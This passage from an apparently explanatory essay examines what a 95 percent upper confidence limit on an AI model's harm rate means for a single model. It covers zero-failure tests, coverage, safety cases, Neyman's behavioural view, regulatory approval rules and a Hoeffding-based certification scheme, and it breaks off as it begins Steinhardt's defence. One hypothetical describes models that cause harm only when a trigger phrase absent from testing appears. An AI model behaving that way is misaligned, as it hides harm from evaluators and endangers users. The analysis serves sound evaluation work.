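# Confidence guarantees and the risk of a single AI model

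## Harm rates, confidence limits and safety cases

A confidence limit, as used here, is an upper bound, calculated from test results, on an unknown quantity such as how often an AI model produces harmful output. The method guarantees that, over repeated use, the bound will be wrong in no more than, say, 5 percent of cases. But a company deciding whether to release a model, or a regulator reviewing that decision, has only one model to judge. Statisticians have disagreed since the 1930s about what the long-run guarantee means for a single case. The disagreement now has practical consequences for AI because some recent proposals would make a system's approval depend on such a limit.

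Suppose a developer sends a model 299 independently chosen test prompts and none of the answers is harmful. The developer writes that it is "95 percent confident that the harm rate is below 1 percent." Other fields use the same wording. For example, the sample-size calculation in a 2023 drug-safety study, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, states that if none of 1,250 patients had a liver event, there would be "95% confidence that the real rate" was below 2.4 per 1,000. A reader could take the developer's statement to mean that this model has a 95 percent chance of having a harm rate below 1 percent, that 95 of every 100 models with no harmful answers in the test have a rate below 1 percent, or that 95 of every 100 tests lead to a true statement. One of these claims can be true when another is false.

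### The harm rate

The harm rate (p) is the probability that a given model causes a defined harm on one randomly drawn use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that this rate is not a property of the model. (Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to provoke bad behavior.) The result of a test depends on the model, but also on how the testers elicit harm, the rule for scoring an answer as harmful, the assumed threat and how the prompts are sampled. Changing any of these other four factors changes the measured rate, even if the model stays the same. For example, a stricter judge who flags borderline answers produces a higher p.

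Harm rates also depend on how prompts are worded. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes of phrasing or format moved leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent. Settings unrelated to the prompt can change the rate too. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) kept one model and one prompt fixed and changed only the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Their p reflects only the randomness of the model's sampling, whereas the developer's p in the opening example also averages over prompts. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for authorizing AI systems, tests the model together with the tools, permissions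 and safeguards around it.

Even the unit of counting can be unclear. Kaur examines Anthropic's published figures for Claude 2, one of its early models. The model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and Anthropic did not report how many of those were bad, so the figures support only a rate per prompt, not the rate per response that users experience.

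From here on, p denotes a rate for a fixed model, configuration, scoring rule and source of prompts.

### The upper limit after a clean test

If each use causes harm with probability p, a single prompt passes without harm with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts all pass with probability

(1 − p)^n.

For p = 1 percent and n = 299 this comes to 0.0495. So a model with a harm rate of exactly 1 percent had slightly less than a 5 percent chance of the clean test that the developer saw, and a worse model had a smaller chance still. The 95 percent upper limit, call it u, is the harm rate at which the chance of a clean test is exactly 5 percent. Setting (1 − u)^n = 0.05 and solving gives

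u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 299 prompts, u is 0.997 percent, which is the basis for the developer's "below 1 percent". Bringing the limit under 10 percent takes 29 clean trials, under 1 percent takes 299, and under 0.1 percent takes 2,995, so each tenfold cut takes about ten times as many trials. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so u is roughly 3/n. Doctors know this shortcut as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications so far. For AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, Kaur puts the limit after a clean run at 0.57 percent, or one in 174.

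Readers can easily mistake a low limit for an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero or 0.9 percent after 299 clean answers. As Srivastava puts it, "a bound is not a measurement." The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same source as real use. Benchmarks often contain many prompts written from a few templates, so a model that passes one prompt in a family tends to pass the rest. With families of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, the standard correction that Kaur applies divides the count by 1.9, so 299 prompts carry about as much information as 157 independent ones. The correction is rough, but when prompts resemble one another, the probability that a bad model passes all of them is higher than (1 − p)^n.

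Most tests of any size turn up some failures. *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) applies the same reasoning to these tests. If a test produces k harmful answers, the upper limit is the harm rate at which k or fewer would have had a 5 percent probability. One harmful answer among the 299 would have raised the developer's limit from 1.0 to about 1.6 percent. The two-sided version adds a lower limit and allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end. With four bad prompts out of 328, Claude 2's interval runs from 0.33 to 3.09 percent.

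The limit from a clean test depends on whether the tester uses the one-sided or the two-sided version. With 299 clean answers, the one-sided limit is 1.0 percent, while the two-sided form, which Nazeri and colleagues use, gives 1.2 percent. The tester has to choose between them beforehand. MIT's course notes *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015) consider a statistician who uses two-sided 99 percent intervals but switches to the tighter one-sided limit whenever the count is zero. With 20 trials, the share of intervals that contain p then drops to about 98.7 percent at some values of p. The loss is small, but it shows that the confidence guarantee depends on what the tester would have done with every possible result, including those that did not occur.

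### Coverage

A confidence guarantee is a promise about coverage. Coverage is the probability, over repeated use of the procedure, that the stated interval contains the true value. To compute it, one fixes a value of the harm rate p, adds up the probabilities of all possible test results whose intervals contain p, and then repeats this for other values of p. The test result is random in this calculation, and so is the limit computed from it, but the harm rate is fixed.

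For the developer's 299 prompts and the one-sided limit, the numbers are these.

| True harm rate p | Chance of a clean test | Chance that the stated limit falls below p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 0 |
| 1% | 4.95% | 4.95% |
| 2% | 0.24% | 1.7% |
| 3% | 0.01% | 2.0% |

If a model's true harm rate is 0.1 percent, the developer's statement can never be wrong, because the lowest limit the test can produce is 0.997 percent. At 1 percent, the statement is wrong exactly when the test finds no harmful answers. At 2 percent, it is also wrong when the test finds one harmful answer, which gives a limit of 1.6 percent. The error in the last column varies but is under 5 percent in every row, and it would be for any other value of p. This is because the limit falls below the true p only when the test finds so few harmful answers that the probability of finding that many or fewer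 is less than 5 percent.

Because this guarantee holds for every value of p, it holds for each model whatever its harm rate, and nobody needs to know how common good and bad models are. Some procedures have a weaker guarantee, under which the 95 percent may hold only on average across many models or many tasks.

The table has no column for the probability that p is below 1 percent given a clean test. Jerzy Neyman, who worked out the general theory of confidence intervals, deliberately excluded such probabilities from it. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937), he gives the example of a statistician who calculates a 99 percent confidence interval of 1 to 2 for some quantity. Neyman says the probability that the quantity lies in that interval is not 99 percent. The quantity is a constant that either lies between 1 and 2 or does not, so its probability of lying there is either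 one or zero.

A posterior probability is the probability of a possible harm rate given the test result. The calculation starts from a prior (the probabilities given to the possible rates before the test) and shifts probability toward the rates that made the result more likely. The answer depends on the prior, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that when no events are observed, even priors chosen to be uninformative can lead to conflicting conclusions.

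### Where a limit sits in a safety case

The developer's sentence would usually be part of a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which it will run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to British nuclear power in 1965. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies the system and its conditions of use, and the objectives define what would count as safe enough. The arguments break each objective into smaller claims until the evidence can address them directly. The developer bears the burden of proof, and reviewers presume the system unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

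Buhl and colleagues give an example of a numerical objective: a probability below one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues have the developer argue that the probability of a catastrophe during a period of deployment is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1 percent. A confidence limit from 299 prompts sits far below such objectives in the structure of a safety case. It supports one small claim, that the harm rate per prompt is below 1 percent under the stated conditions of use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classes this type of evidence as empirical, along with other testing and red-teaming. Reaching a conclusion about deaths per year requires further claims about how many prompts there will be, what a harmful answer leads to and which safeguards catch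 it.

At that lower level, the limit can determine whether a claim is supported. Under Srivastava's rules, a claim about a rate is supported only if the upper limit is at or below a threshold that the evaluators fixed before the test. The 299 clean answers would support a claim that the rate is at most 1 percent. They would leave a claim of at most 0.1 percent unresolved, and the rules do not count an unresolved claim as safe. Levy and Perl would give the limit more weight. In their scheme, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, and a system is certified if and only if the upper limit on its failure rate does not exceed that probability. For an automatic braking system, they use aviation's figure of one failure in a billion hours. If each hour of driving were one independent trial, the zero-failure formula would require about three billion hours without a failure.

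Coverage is a property of a process, but a safety case has to reach a conclusion about the outcome for one system. Buhl and colleagues say explicitly that it must conclude that the system is safe enough, and that a conclusion about process, such as that the developer used the best available tests, is not enough. Levy and Perl move from the process to the system in a sentence on the limits of their method, where they describe α, the error rate of the procedure, as the probability that the true failure rate exceeds the certified threshold. Taken literally, this means that with α at 5 percent, a certified system has a 5 percent chance of being worse than the threshold. The calculation behind the table shows instead that a system worse than the threshold has at most a 5 percent chance of being certified.

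There are four views on whether, and how, the 95 percent can support a claim about the particular model being assessed. Neyman held that the figure describes the procedure and that no such probability applies to a limit computed for one model. Others apply the 95 percent to the single case by default and withdraw it only when somebody knows a fact that sets the case apart. Bayesian statisticians hold that a probability for one model's harm rate has to start from a prior. A fourth group keeps coverage but insists on conditioning it on what is already known, whether that is the test result, the type of task or the model itself.

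## Ways of sampling models and tasks

The four views differ partly because their supporters imagine repeating different things. In AI testing, what repeats over the long run can be the test of one model, the choice of model, or the choice of task, and "95 percent of the time" means something different in each case. The six setups below differ in what is random and what is fixed, and so in what the 95 percent means for one named model, here called M.

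### One model tested again and again

Textbooks usually explain coverage by imagining many repetitions of a single experiment. To repeat a test of an AI model M, the developer leaves M unchanged and draws 299 fresh prompts from the same source. The prompts are random, while M and its harm rate p are fixed, so the 95 percent refers to the share of these repeated tests in which the confidence bound on p is correct.

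Lee (2026) sets out the mathematics in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*. Each test scores 1 if its stated interval contains p and 0 otherwise. The scores are independent, and each has the same probability of being 1, which is the coverage at p. By the strong law of large numbers, the average score over an endless series of tests converges to that coverage with probability one. If M's harm rate were 1 percent, for example, the share of correct limits would approach 95.05 percent.

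This guarantees that a long series of fresh tests of M itself would produce a wrong limit at most 5 percent of the time. But a developer who ran such a series would combine the results. *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals* raises this objection with ten measurements of one particle's mass. Physicists would combine the data if they could, and would then have a single experiment again. Likewise, ten clean tests of M would become one clean test with 2,990 prompts and a limit of 0.1 percent. The developer would still have to explain what the 95 percent means for that one limit.

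### Many models, each tested once

Neyman's long run could include many different problems. In 1937, he described a statistician who works on a thousand estimation problems, each with its own unknown quantity and probability law. If every procedure has 99 percent coverage, about 99 percent of the statistician's statements will be correct. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977), Neyman disputed a claim he often heard, that the error rates of hypothesis tests have a frequency meaning only if someone tests the same hypothesis many times. He put problems from astronomy, highway traffic and radiation biology into one "very heterogeneous" sequence, and suggested that doubters simulate a few hundred unrelated tests on a computer.

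Suppose an evaluator tests N different models once each, with fresh prompts for each model. The harm rates are fixed and can be anything, and only the prompts are random. Let e_i be the probability that the limit for model i falls below that model's harm rate. Per-model coverage means that e_i is at most 0.05 for every model. The share of wrong limits then has an expected value equal to the average of the e_i, which cannot exceed 0.05 either. If the tests are independent, the variance of that share is

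(1/N²) × Σ e_i(1 − e_i) ≤ 0.0475/N,

which goes to zero as N grows. This is the law of large numbers at work: in the long run, at least about 95 percent of the limits are true. With 1,000 models the standard deviation is at most 0.7 percentage points, so the evaluator would very rarely see more than 7 percent of the limits turn out wrong.

The share of wrong limits stays below 5 percent whatever the mix of models, and the mix affects only how far below. If 60 percent of the models had a harm rate of 0.1 percent, 30 percent a rate of 1 percent and 10 percent a rate of 2 percent, about 1.7 percent of the limits would be wrong. If all the models had a rate of 1 percent, 4.95 percent would be wrong. *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism* (Berger, 2022) proves the general case, in which even the promised level can differ from one problem to the next. Berger calls accuracy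 in repeated real use "the gold standard" for frequentist methods and finds imaginary repetitions of one problem less compelling.

However, it does matter whether developers draw their prompts independently. Suppose they all use the same randomly drawn set of 299 prompts, as they might with a public benchmark. If that set happens to contain few prompts that provoke harm, the limits will be too low for many models at once. The share of wrong limits would still average at most 5 percent over hypothetical redraws of the set, but it could be much higher for the one set that everybody uses.

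For M, the 95 percent means that its limit is one of a series of statements, nearly all of which are true. That may be enough for an insurer with policies on a thousand models. *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals* notes that insurance companies may rely on coverage, but that nobody can deduce from it the probability that an individual result is true, which a decision requires. Coverage is also hard to check. Prosper (2018), in *Probability and Statistical Inference*, points out that all the confidence intervals ever published must have some coverage, but that nobody knows the true values needed to calculate it.

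### A population with five bad models in every hundred

Neyman contrasted two kinds of estimation problem in a 1977 paper. In one, a government wants a single figure about a country's farms on a past date, and that figure is a fixed unknown number. In the other, a clinic measures the blood sugar of thousands of patients, whose true values vary and have a distribution. An evaluator can treat AI models like the patients, as draws from a population. The evaluator can then give the weaker guarantee mentioned earlier, which holds only on average over the population.

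Suppose that 95 of every 100 models in a population have a harm rate of 0.1 percent in real use. The other five have a rate of 3 percent, but cause harm only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase, which the test never includes. The evaluator picks a model at random, runs 299 prompts and calculates the usual limit. For the 95 good models, as before, the limit is always right. For the five bad ones the test is always clean, so the limit is always 0.997 percent and always wrong. Average coverage is

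0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95,

while per-model coverage for the five is zero. Both the model and the prompts are random here, and the make-up of the population is fixed. The 95 percent counts models. Retesting one of the five with fresh prompts from the same source would never correct the error. An evaluator who skipped the tests and simply wrote "below 1 percent" for every model would have the same average coverage.

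More generally, if model type j makes up a share w_j of the population and has coverage c_j, average coverage is the sum of w_j × c_j, so it changes with the population. If models with the trigger became 20 percent of the total, coverage would drop to 80 percent even though the test and the formula were the same. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physicists* (2015) states that the confidence level belongs to an ensemble of statements and may change if the ensemble does. Per-model coverage of at least 95 percent guarantees average coverage of at least 95 percent in any population, because an average of numbers that are all at least 0.95 is itself at least 0.95. Conversely, a procedure that reaches 95 percent in every possible population must reach it for each model, since a population can consist of copies of a single model.

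Some frequentists accept the weaker guarantee. In *Constructing Ensembles of Pseudo-Experiments*, Demortier considers a simple 68 percent interval for the average number of random events, such as particle decays, in a fixed period. Its coverage jumps up and down as the true average changes, and is 80 percent at 2.6 but 61 percent at 2.7. The highs and lows roughly cancel over a range of nearby values. Physicists may object that they sometimes measure one constant of nature repeatedly and want coverage for that constant. Demortier suggests in reply that detector calibrations and efficiencies change between measurements, so some averaging takes place anyway. That seems reasonable when small changes in conditions can turn bad coverage into good. Such averaging does not help with the trigger phrase, because the five models stay in the bad group however often the evaluator redraws the prompts.

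If the evaluator picked M at random and knows nothing else about it, there was a 95 percent chance of picking a model whose limit is right. The 95 percent applies only to the random pick, because for M itself the procedure is either always right or always wrong.

### One model with all its failures in one type of task

The same arithmetic applies within a single model. Conformal prediction methods turn a model's prediction into a set of possible answers that contains the correct one in, say, 95 percent of new cases. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) write this coverage as a weighted average over groups of cases, and note that coverage in some groups may fall below the promised level.

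In an extreme case, M receives questions of 20 equally common types. Its answer sets always contain the correct answer for 19 of them and never for the twentieth, drug doses for children. M is fixed and the tasks are random, so 95 percent is the share of tasks for which the set contains the correct answer. This figure describes M, but only for that mix of questions. In a children's hospital where half the questions are about these doses, coverage would be 50 percent, and a nurse who asked only about doses would never get a set containing the correct answer.

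The developer's limit on the overall harm rate, p, similarly allows high harm rates on uncommon types of task. If a type of task makes up a share s of all use and the model causes harm in a fraction f of those tasks, that type contributes s × f to p. A limit of 1 percent on p therefore limits f only to 1 percent divided by s. If the type makes up 5 percent of use, f can be as high as 20 percent. If it makes up less than 1 percent, the model could cause harm every time without exceeding the limit.

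A developer can run this calculation in reverse to limit the error rate in each group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that an overall error rate of α × δ guarantees an error rate of at most α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of cases. To keep errors to 5 percent in every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases, the developer would need 99.5 percent coverage overall, which would generally make the prediction sets extremely wide.

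The 95 percent in conformal prediction also conceals a second average. As *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) notes, it is an average over both the new case and the calibration data, meaning the earlier cases that determine how large the sets must be. But a developer calibrates M only once. Angelopoulos and colleagues work out how far the coverage of one calibrated system can stray from the average. With n independent calibration cases and no tied scores, it follows a beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For 299 cases and a target of 95 percent, the standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points, so the true coverage of M as calibrated could easily be 93 or 97 percent. (Calibrating on several models with many tasks each would add a further level of averaging.)

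The two guarantees need different assumptions. The guarantee about the average only requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the next case is like one more draw from the same source. The guarantee about a single calibration requires independent draws, because exchangeable cases can share a common influence, and then a larger sample does not necessarily bring the coverage closer to 95 percent.

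### Earlier models from one training process

A developer with a long record might argue from its earlier models. Suppose a training process produces unsafe models with an unknown frequency q. The developer draws 59 of its models at random, and all of them prove safe. The formula for a clean test applies again, with models in place of prompts. If q were 5 percent, the probability of 59 safe models would be

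0.95^59 ≈ 0.048,

and it would be lower still for a larger q. So the developer can state with 95 percent confidence that at most 5 percent of such models are unsafe. With 58 models the probability would be 0.051, just too high. To bring the limit on q below 1 percent, the developer would need 299 safe models, which is a great many training runs.

In this statement, the 5 percent is a share of models from the process, and the 95 percent is a share of batches of 59 models. The process and its q are fixed, and the choice of models is random. The result applies to M, which the developer has not tested, only if M is exchangeable with the earlier 59. If M uses ten times the computing power or a new kind of training data, it can't be treated as just another draw from the same process.

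The calculation can also fail if the models share an origin. Suppose that each run of the process begins by training a base model, that one base in ten is unsafe, and that all versions fine-tuned from a base inherit its condition. If the 59 models are versions of one base, the chance that they are all safe is 90 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for 59 independent models. Finding all 59 safe is therefore only weak evidence that a new base would be safe, though in this example it guarantees that a sixtieth version of the same base would be.

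A weaker guarantee still holds if the models are exchangeable but not independent. If exactly one of 60 exchangeable models is unsafe, it is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance that it comes last is one in 60. Before any results are known, the chance of seeing 59 safe models followed by an unsafe one is therefore at most 1.7 percent. The chance that the sixtieth is unsafe given that the first 59 were safe can be larger, because a run of 59 safe models may itself be unlikely.

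All of this assumes that the developer knows which earlier models were safe. Neyman's clinic similarly has only imperfect measurements of its patients' blood sugar, not the true values, and he writes that getting from the distribution of one to that of the other "constitutes quite a problem". A developer who has only test results faces the same problem, because 59 models with clean tests are weaker evidence than 59 models known to be safe.

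### A procedure that ignores the data

Suppose the evaluator does not test M and instead rolls a 20-sided die. On a 1, the evaluator reports an empty interval. On any other number, the evaluator reports that M's harm rate, p, lies between 0 and 1. Every harm rate lies in that range, so the reported interval contains p with a probability of exactly 95 percent. This is true whatever p is, so the procedure has per-model coverage, and the same coverage in every population of models. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* notes that a procedure of this kind even meets a guarantee for each individual type of case, and calls it "meaningless" because it reveals nothing about the data.

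Only the die roll is random, so the 95 percent is the share of rolls that produce an interval containing p, and it gives no information about M. Once the evaluator has seen the roll, 95 percent no longer makes sense as a description of the interval, because the full interval certainly contains p and the empty one certainly does not.

Researchers use such procedures to check their measures of performance. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a "Trivial Predictor", which does not need a die, as a baseline. For a target of 95 percent, it produces 19 infinite sets and one empty set in every 20 cases, so its coverage returns to exactly 95 percent at the end of each cycle.

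The example proves that coverage is not sufficient for a useful claim about a model, but it does not prove that informative procedures with the same coverage are useless. *Bayes with No Shame* treats coverage as a constraint and compares the procedures that meet it by the expected length of their sets. The die's intervals have an average length of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a model with a harm rate of 0.1 percent, the one-sided limit from 299 prompts gives an interval with an average length of about 0.012. That limit uses the model's answers to rule out nearly all possible harm rates.

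Even so, an informative procedure can have a milder form of the same defect. Berger gives an example with two observations of an unknown number θ, each equally likely to be θ + 1 or θ − 1. If the observations differ, the procedure reports their average, which is θ. If they agree, it subtracts 1 from their common value, which gives θ half the time. The procedure is right 75 percent of the time overall, but anyone who has seen the observations knows that its answer is certain to be right if they differ and has a 50 percent chance of being right if they agree.

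### Which population to count a model in

Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many populations, and the frequency of correct statements can differ between them. M may belong to the models tested this year, a particular developer's models and the models fine-tuned for medicine, all at once. In the example with the trigger phrase, average coverage is 95 percent over the whole population but could be 60 percent among models from a supplier whose training data contained the phrase. Both figures can be correct, and M may belong to both groups.

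Demortier says that a frequentist reading of any measurement needs a reference set, the ensemble of experiments that one considers the actual experiment to be part of. Lee, citing the philosopher Alan Hájek, argues that one has to choose a single reference class to get a probability. Choosing the narrowest class, which contains only M with the test result it actually had, does not solve the problem, because the frequency of correct limits is then either zero or one, and one would have to know p to know which.

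Per-model coverage removes part of the difficulty. A procedure with at least 95 percent coverage for every model also has at least 95 percent coverage in every group when an evaluator sorts models by developer, size or intended use. This no longer holds if the evaluator sorts by test result. For a model with a harm rate of exactly 1 percent, for example, the limit from 299 prompts is wrong after every clean test, so the error rate among models that pass can be far from 5 percent. Per-model coverage also gives no guarantee for separate types of task, because it concerns M's overall harm rate.

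| Setup | Random part | Fixed part | What the 95 percent counts | What follows for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, repeated tests | Prompts | M and its harm rate | Tests of M | Fresh tests of M would give a wrong limit at most 5 percent of the time |
| Many models, one test each | Prompts for each model | The models, in any mix | Limits for different models | M's limit belongs to a series in which at least about 95 percent are true |
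| Five bad models in every hundred | Choice of model, and prompts | Make-up of the population | Models | M's limit is always right or always wrong, depending on its group |
| One model, many tasks | Tasks | M and the mix of tasks | Tasks given to M | 95 percent coverage over the mix, possibly none for one type of task |
| 59 safe earlier models | Choice of models | Training process and its share of unsafe models | Batches of 59 models | At most 5 percent of such models are unsafe, which bears on M only if M is exchangeable with them |
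| Procedure that ignores the data | Roll of a die | M and its harm rate | Rolls | Nothing |

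## The view that the guarantee belongs to the procedure

The 95 percent was not the probability that the limit calculated for M is right in any of the six setups. Neyman did not see this as a defect. He wanted statistics to supply rules for action, and a person can know how often a rule leads to errors without knowing whether it led to one in a particular case.

### Rules of behaviour

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, considered a group of stars that appear close together in the sky. The stars may form a system, or they may lie in nearly the same direction by chance. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand had doubted that a probability calculation could settle such questions, and Neyman and Pearson agreed with him about any one group of stars. They proposed to look instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep mistakes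 rare in the long run. Under one such rule, a statistician calculates some feature of the data and rejects the hypothesis whenever the result exceeds a fixed value. The rule does not show whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case, but the statistician can often prove that it rejects a true hypothesis no more than once in a hundred times.

Neyman later called this "inductive behavior", as in his 1957 paper *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*. In 1977 he explained that the term means adjusting one's actions to observations, and that he chose it to contrast with the "inductive reasoning" of Ronald Fisher, who rejected the behavioural reading. Neyman's example was a crook who loads a die, throws it many times to learn how often each side comes up, and bets accordingly. Insurance companies use mortality tables in the same way.

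A confidence procedure is a rule of this kind. Its user calculates two limits from the data and will then, in Neyman's words, "assert (or act on the assumption)" that the unknown quantity θ lies between them. The 95 percent applies to the limits while they are still random, before anyone has observed the data. It no longer applies once the limits are particular numbers, as in his example of the interval from 1 to 2.

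In 1937 Neyman compared the statistician to a casino owner. Gamblers can bet on whatever they like, and the casino's chance of losing is the same for every bet. The owner therefore knows roughly how the casino will do over many games without knowing anything about the gamblers. But learning that the ball stopped at number 1 does not help the owner guess how they bet. In the same way, the data from one test do not turn the procedure's error rate into a probability for θ.

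Historians and philosophers disagree about how much of Neyman's thinking this view captures. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues in *Can't Take the Fiducial Out of Fisher* that the view grew out of an attempt to make sense of Fisher's interval method. Fisher had written in 1930 of a "definite probability statement about the unknown parameter", and Neyman avoided the apparent fallacy by attaching the probability to the method. Another post on her blog, *Neyman distinguishing tests of statistical hypotheses and tests of significance* (2015), calls the purely behavioural picture of him "largely a fable". Whatever Neyman privately thought, the behavioural version needs the fewest assumptions and translates directly into a rule for regulators.

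### An approval rule and its proof

Suppose a regulator counts a model as unsafe if its harm rate p is at or above a threshold t, and approves a model only when the 95 percent upper limit, u, is below t. Take any unsafe model. If the regulator approves it, u was below t, and since t is no larger than p, u was also below p. Every mistaken approval is therefore a case in which the upper limit was wrong, which gives

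P(approval | p) = P(u < t | p) ≤ P(u < p | p) ≤ 0.05 for every p ≥ t.

The last step of the proof uses per-model coverage. The proof assumes no prior, so the regulator does not need to know how many of the submitted models are unsafe. If 200 unsafe models are submitted, the regulator will approve at most 10 of them on average.

With a threshold of 1 percent and 299 prompts, the rule amounts to approving a model only if it gives no harmful responses in the test. A model with a harm rate of 2 percent has a 0.24 percent chance of passing.

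The rule limits the share of unsafe models that the regulator approves, but any share of the approved models could still be unsafe. If developers submitted only unsafe models, every approved model would be unsafe, and the proof's guarantee would still hold.

The regulator also has to decide which mistake matters more. Neyman discusses a test of whether a food additive causes cancer. The manufacturer most wants to avoid calling a harmless chemical carcinogenic, while consumers most want to avoid the opposite error, so each would apply the 5 percent limit to a different mistake. The rule above limits the error that matters most to consumers. A manufacturer's version would reject a model only if a model at the 1 percent threshold had less than a 5 percent chance of doing as badly. With 299 prompts, that means rejection after seven or more harmful answers. A model with a harm rate of 2 percent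 would then have a 61 percent chance of approval, compared with 0.24 percent under the rule above. Both rules could be described as having a "5 percent error rate". Neyman and Pearson had compared the choice to deciding how many judges' votes should convict a prisoner, and left the balance between the two errors to the investigator.

A rule that protects users can also reject safe models. After 299 prompts, the rule approves a model with a harm rate of 0.5 percent, half the threshold, only 22 percent of the time. The probability of avoiding this second kind of error is called the test's power, and Neyman complained that textbooks neglected it. He thought an experiment was not worth performing if it had a 1 percent error rate but only a 2 percent chance of detecting a large effect. The regulator can increase power by asking for more prompts. With 2,000 prompts, the same rule allows up to 12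 harmful answers and approves the model with the 0.5 percent rate about 79 percent of the time, while the chance of approving an unsafe model stays below 5 percent.

The proof assumes that the regulator has fixed the whole rule beforehand, including the number of attempts. Neyman credits the mathematician Émile Borel with the requirement to choose the criterion before looking at the results. If a developer can resubmit an unchanged model up to five times, with fresh prompts each time, a model at the threshold has a 22 percent chance of passing at least once. The 5 percent would then hold for each attempt but not for the procedure the regulator runs.

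### A certification framework based on Hoeffding's inequality

Levy and Perl's certification scheme applies a rule of this type to regulation. In the first stage, the public authority sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances, ε, under which the system must work. In the second, statistical tools called RoMA and gRoMA calculate what Levy and Perl call a "definitive, auditable upper bound" on the failure rate, without access to the model's internals. This separation fits Neyman's view that the choice of an acceptable error is subjective and lies outside mathematics.

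The automatic braking system in their example has to recognize pedestrians. The developer draws images that the system classifies correctly and creates many disturbed versions of each, with glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise. For each version, RoMA records the highest score that the system gives to any wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the curve to calculate the probability that a random disturbance causes a misclassification. gRoMA averages these probabilities over the images and adds a margin for sampling error. The calculation excludes images that the system misclassifies without any disturbance, so the result measures only how robust the system's correct answers are.

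The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which covers the average of n independent values between 0 and 1. It states that the true mean exceeds the observed average by m or more with probability at most e^(−2nm²). Setting this to 5 percent gives

m = √(ln 20 / 2n).

For 299 clean trials the observed average is zero, so the upper limit is m, about 7.1 percent. The exact method gives 1.0 percent. Both limits are valid for the same data, but Hoeffding's is higher because it allows for results that vary as widely as possible, and results vary little when failures are rare. A model with a harm rate just above 7.1 percent would produce 299 clean answers about three times in ten billion tests, so the real risk of error after a clean test is far smaller than the stated 5 percent. A developer using Hoeffding's inequality would need 14,979 clean trials, instead of 299, to bring the limit down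 to 1 percent.

Neyman would have required both methods to have correct coverage, and then preferred the one that gave more precise answers. In 1977 he simulated 100 experiments with ten observations each, and estimated an unknown length by two procedures with 90 percent coverage. Both produced intervals that contained the true value about 90 times in 100, but one procedure's intervals were on average little more than a third as long as the other's.

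The difference is very large at the failure rates that Levy and Perl have in mind. They note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples are needed for a δ of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence. The answer is about 2.3 billion billion. The exact formula for a test with no failures gives 4.6 billion, which is 500 million times smaller but still out of reach for most physical tests. However, the exact formula works only for pass-or-fail results. gRoMA averages probabilities, which is a reason to use an inequality that works for any value between 0 and 1.

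Levy and Perl list several limits of their method. It gives no formal guarantee if the scores do not follow a normal distribution even after transformation, which often happens when language models are tested with typing errors. Random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and the certificate becomes invalid if conditions of use move outside ε. They acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and may force developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. The braking example is a proof of concept and does not test a real system.

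The assumption of a normal distribution seems the most serious of these problems. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error from drawing a limited number of images, but not the error from fitting the wrong curve to each one. Levy and Perl cite a comparison in support of the fit, in which RoMA's probabilities were off by less than 1 percent on networks of 300 neurons, small enough for exact calculation. If that means percentage points, as it does in their language-model example, the error could be up to ten million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

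They also write that a new test of the same system "either confirms or defeats the original certificate". But a certified system can be safe and still fail a second test. Under the 299-prompt rule, a model with a harm rate of 0.5 percent would fail 78 percent of the time. The regulator should not approve a model on the evidence of a failed test, but the failure does not establish that the model is unsafe.

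### Steinhardt's defence and Yudkowsky's reply

All these guarantees require that the test cases come from a known random source. In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt disputes the common criticism that frequentist methods, which include confidence intervals, therefore fail when cases are not independent. His main example is online learning, in which a program makes predictions one at a time and gets feedback after each on how wrong it was.

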